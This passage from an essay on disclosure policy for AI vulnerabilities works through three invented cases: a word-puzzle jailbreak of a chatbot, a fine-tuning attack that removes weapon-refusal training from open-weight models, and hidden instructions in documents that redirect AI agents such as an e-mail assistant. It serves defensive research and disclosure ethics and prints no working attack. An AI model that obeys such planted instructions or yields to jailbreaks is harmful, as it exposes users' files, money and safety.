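Whether to publish depends on the attack, as three invented cases show. In the first, Nadia, who earlier found the router flaw, discovers that a type of word puzzle makes a chatbot give instructions it should refuse to give. The company that makes the chatbot runs the model on its own computers and can build a filter in two weeks.

If she publishes everything today, anyone can use the method for those two weeks. Other defenders gain little in that time, because only the company can install the filter. If she tells them and never publishes, the company has less reason to hurry, outsiders can't check the filter, and developers of other chatbots may not learn that theirs have the same weakness.

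A short delay is better than either. Nadia can tell this company and the developers of similar models, and set a publication date 30 days away. When she publishes, she can describe the technique, the version she tested, the number of attempts and the success rate, but leave out the dangerous answers. Other researchers can then check the result by trying the technique on a request that the model refuses but that would be harmless to answer.

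Several facts could change this plan:

- If people are already sharing the puzzle on public forums, waiting protects few users, so she should publish sooner.
- If the filter catches only her exact wording, more time won't produce a real fix. She should say so on the agreed date and leave out the variations that still work.
- If the instructions could help someone kill thousands of people, she should keep the technique private for longer and let independent experts test the repair.
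- If other chatbots give the same instructions without any trick, there is little to protect by waiting.

A researcher deciding whether to publish an attack would also like to know how soon somebody else will find it. The earlier calculation about the rediscovery of software flaws applies to jailbreaks too, but nobody has a good estimate of how often they are rediscovered.

### Weights that nobody can recall

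In the second case, a laboratory lets anyone download a model's weights and says it has trained the model so that nobody can retrain it to help make weapons. A team of researchers then removes this protection with a few hours of computing.

Rando and colleagues explain why such protection is hard to provide and to test. Attackers can edit their own copies of the model as well as change the prompt. Nobody can stop them from doing so, so the defence has to ensure that no edit restores the dangerous ability while leaving the model useful. A tester looking for such an edit often has to search a space with a thousand times as many dimensions as the space of inputs, and has more settings to get wrong. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that the protection works.

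Delaying publication does not protect the copies of the model that people already have. Private reporting might help the laboratory improve its next model, but everyone else would still believe the protection works. Another laboratory might then rely on the same technique when releasing a more dangerous model. Full publication would correct that belief, but it would also give attackers a program that works permanently on every existing copy.

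Publishing only some of the details is therefore the best choice here. The team should promptly publish that the protection fails, how much computing the attack took, and how much of the dangerous ability the attack restored. It can give the program and exact settings only to the laboratory and researchers who test such defences. Transluce's exception for models with public weights allows similar restraint. The restriction may not last long, since a capable model could help others reconstruct the program.

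The decision depends most on whether the laboratory has released the weights. If it hasn't, the team should first report the attack privately, because the laboratory can still cancel the release. If the attack is just ordinary retraining that any competent engineer would try, withholding the program protects nobody. The team can also publish everything if the unprotected model is no more dangerous than others already available. But if the restored ability is much greater than anything attackers already have, the team should publish only that the protection failed, because even revealing how much computing the attack used may help attackers too much.

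### A weakness that all agents share

The third case is a way of hiding instructions in a document that works on nearly every AI agent, including the e-mail assistant that Leila used to send her lease. Users like her are at risk and may not know that their assistant is vulnerable. No one has a complete list of the companies that have built agents on other companies' models, and there are so many that warning them all privately would amount to publishing the method.

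A fix may also never come, however long the embargo lasts. But users and companies can reduce the danger now, for instance by requiring a person to approve every payment. They need to know about the weakness to do that, so the finder should describe it publicly soon and explain how to limit the damage.

Publishing a working attack on a particular product requires more care. An e-mail company might need a few weeks to stop its agent from sending files to unfamiliar addresses. Whoever finds the attack can report it to the company privately, set a short fixed deadline, and publish the details afterwards. Meanwhile, researchers can test the general method in a simulation such as AgentDojo, where nobody loses real money. Publishing a ready-made attack on every product at once would mostly help people who couldn't have built it themselves.

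This plan would change if the cause were a fault in ordinary software that all the agents used. A coordinator could then arrange a normal embargo while the software's maintainers wrote a patch. If criminals were already using the method, defenders would immediately need enough detail to recognise it in their logs. If the hidden text could spread by making each agent send it to others, as the 1988 worm spread between computers, the finder should keep the working version private for longer. If someone found a way to separate instructions from data inside a model, as parameterised queries do for databases, it would make sense to delay publication until developers had installed it.
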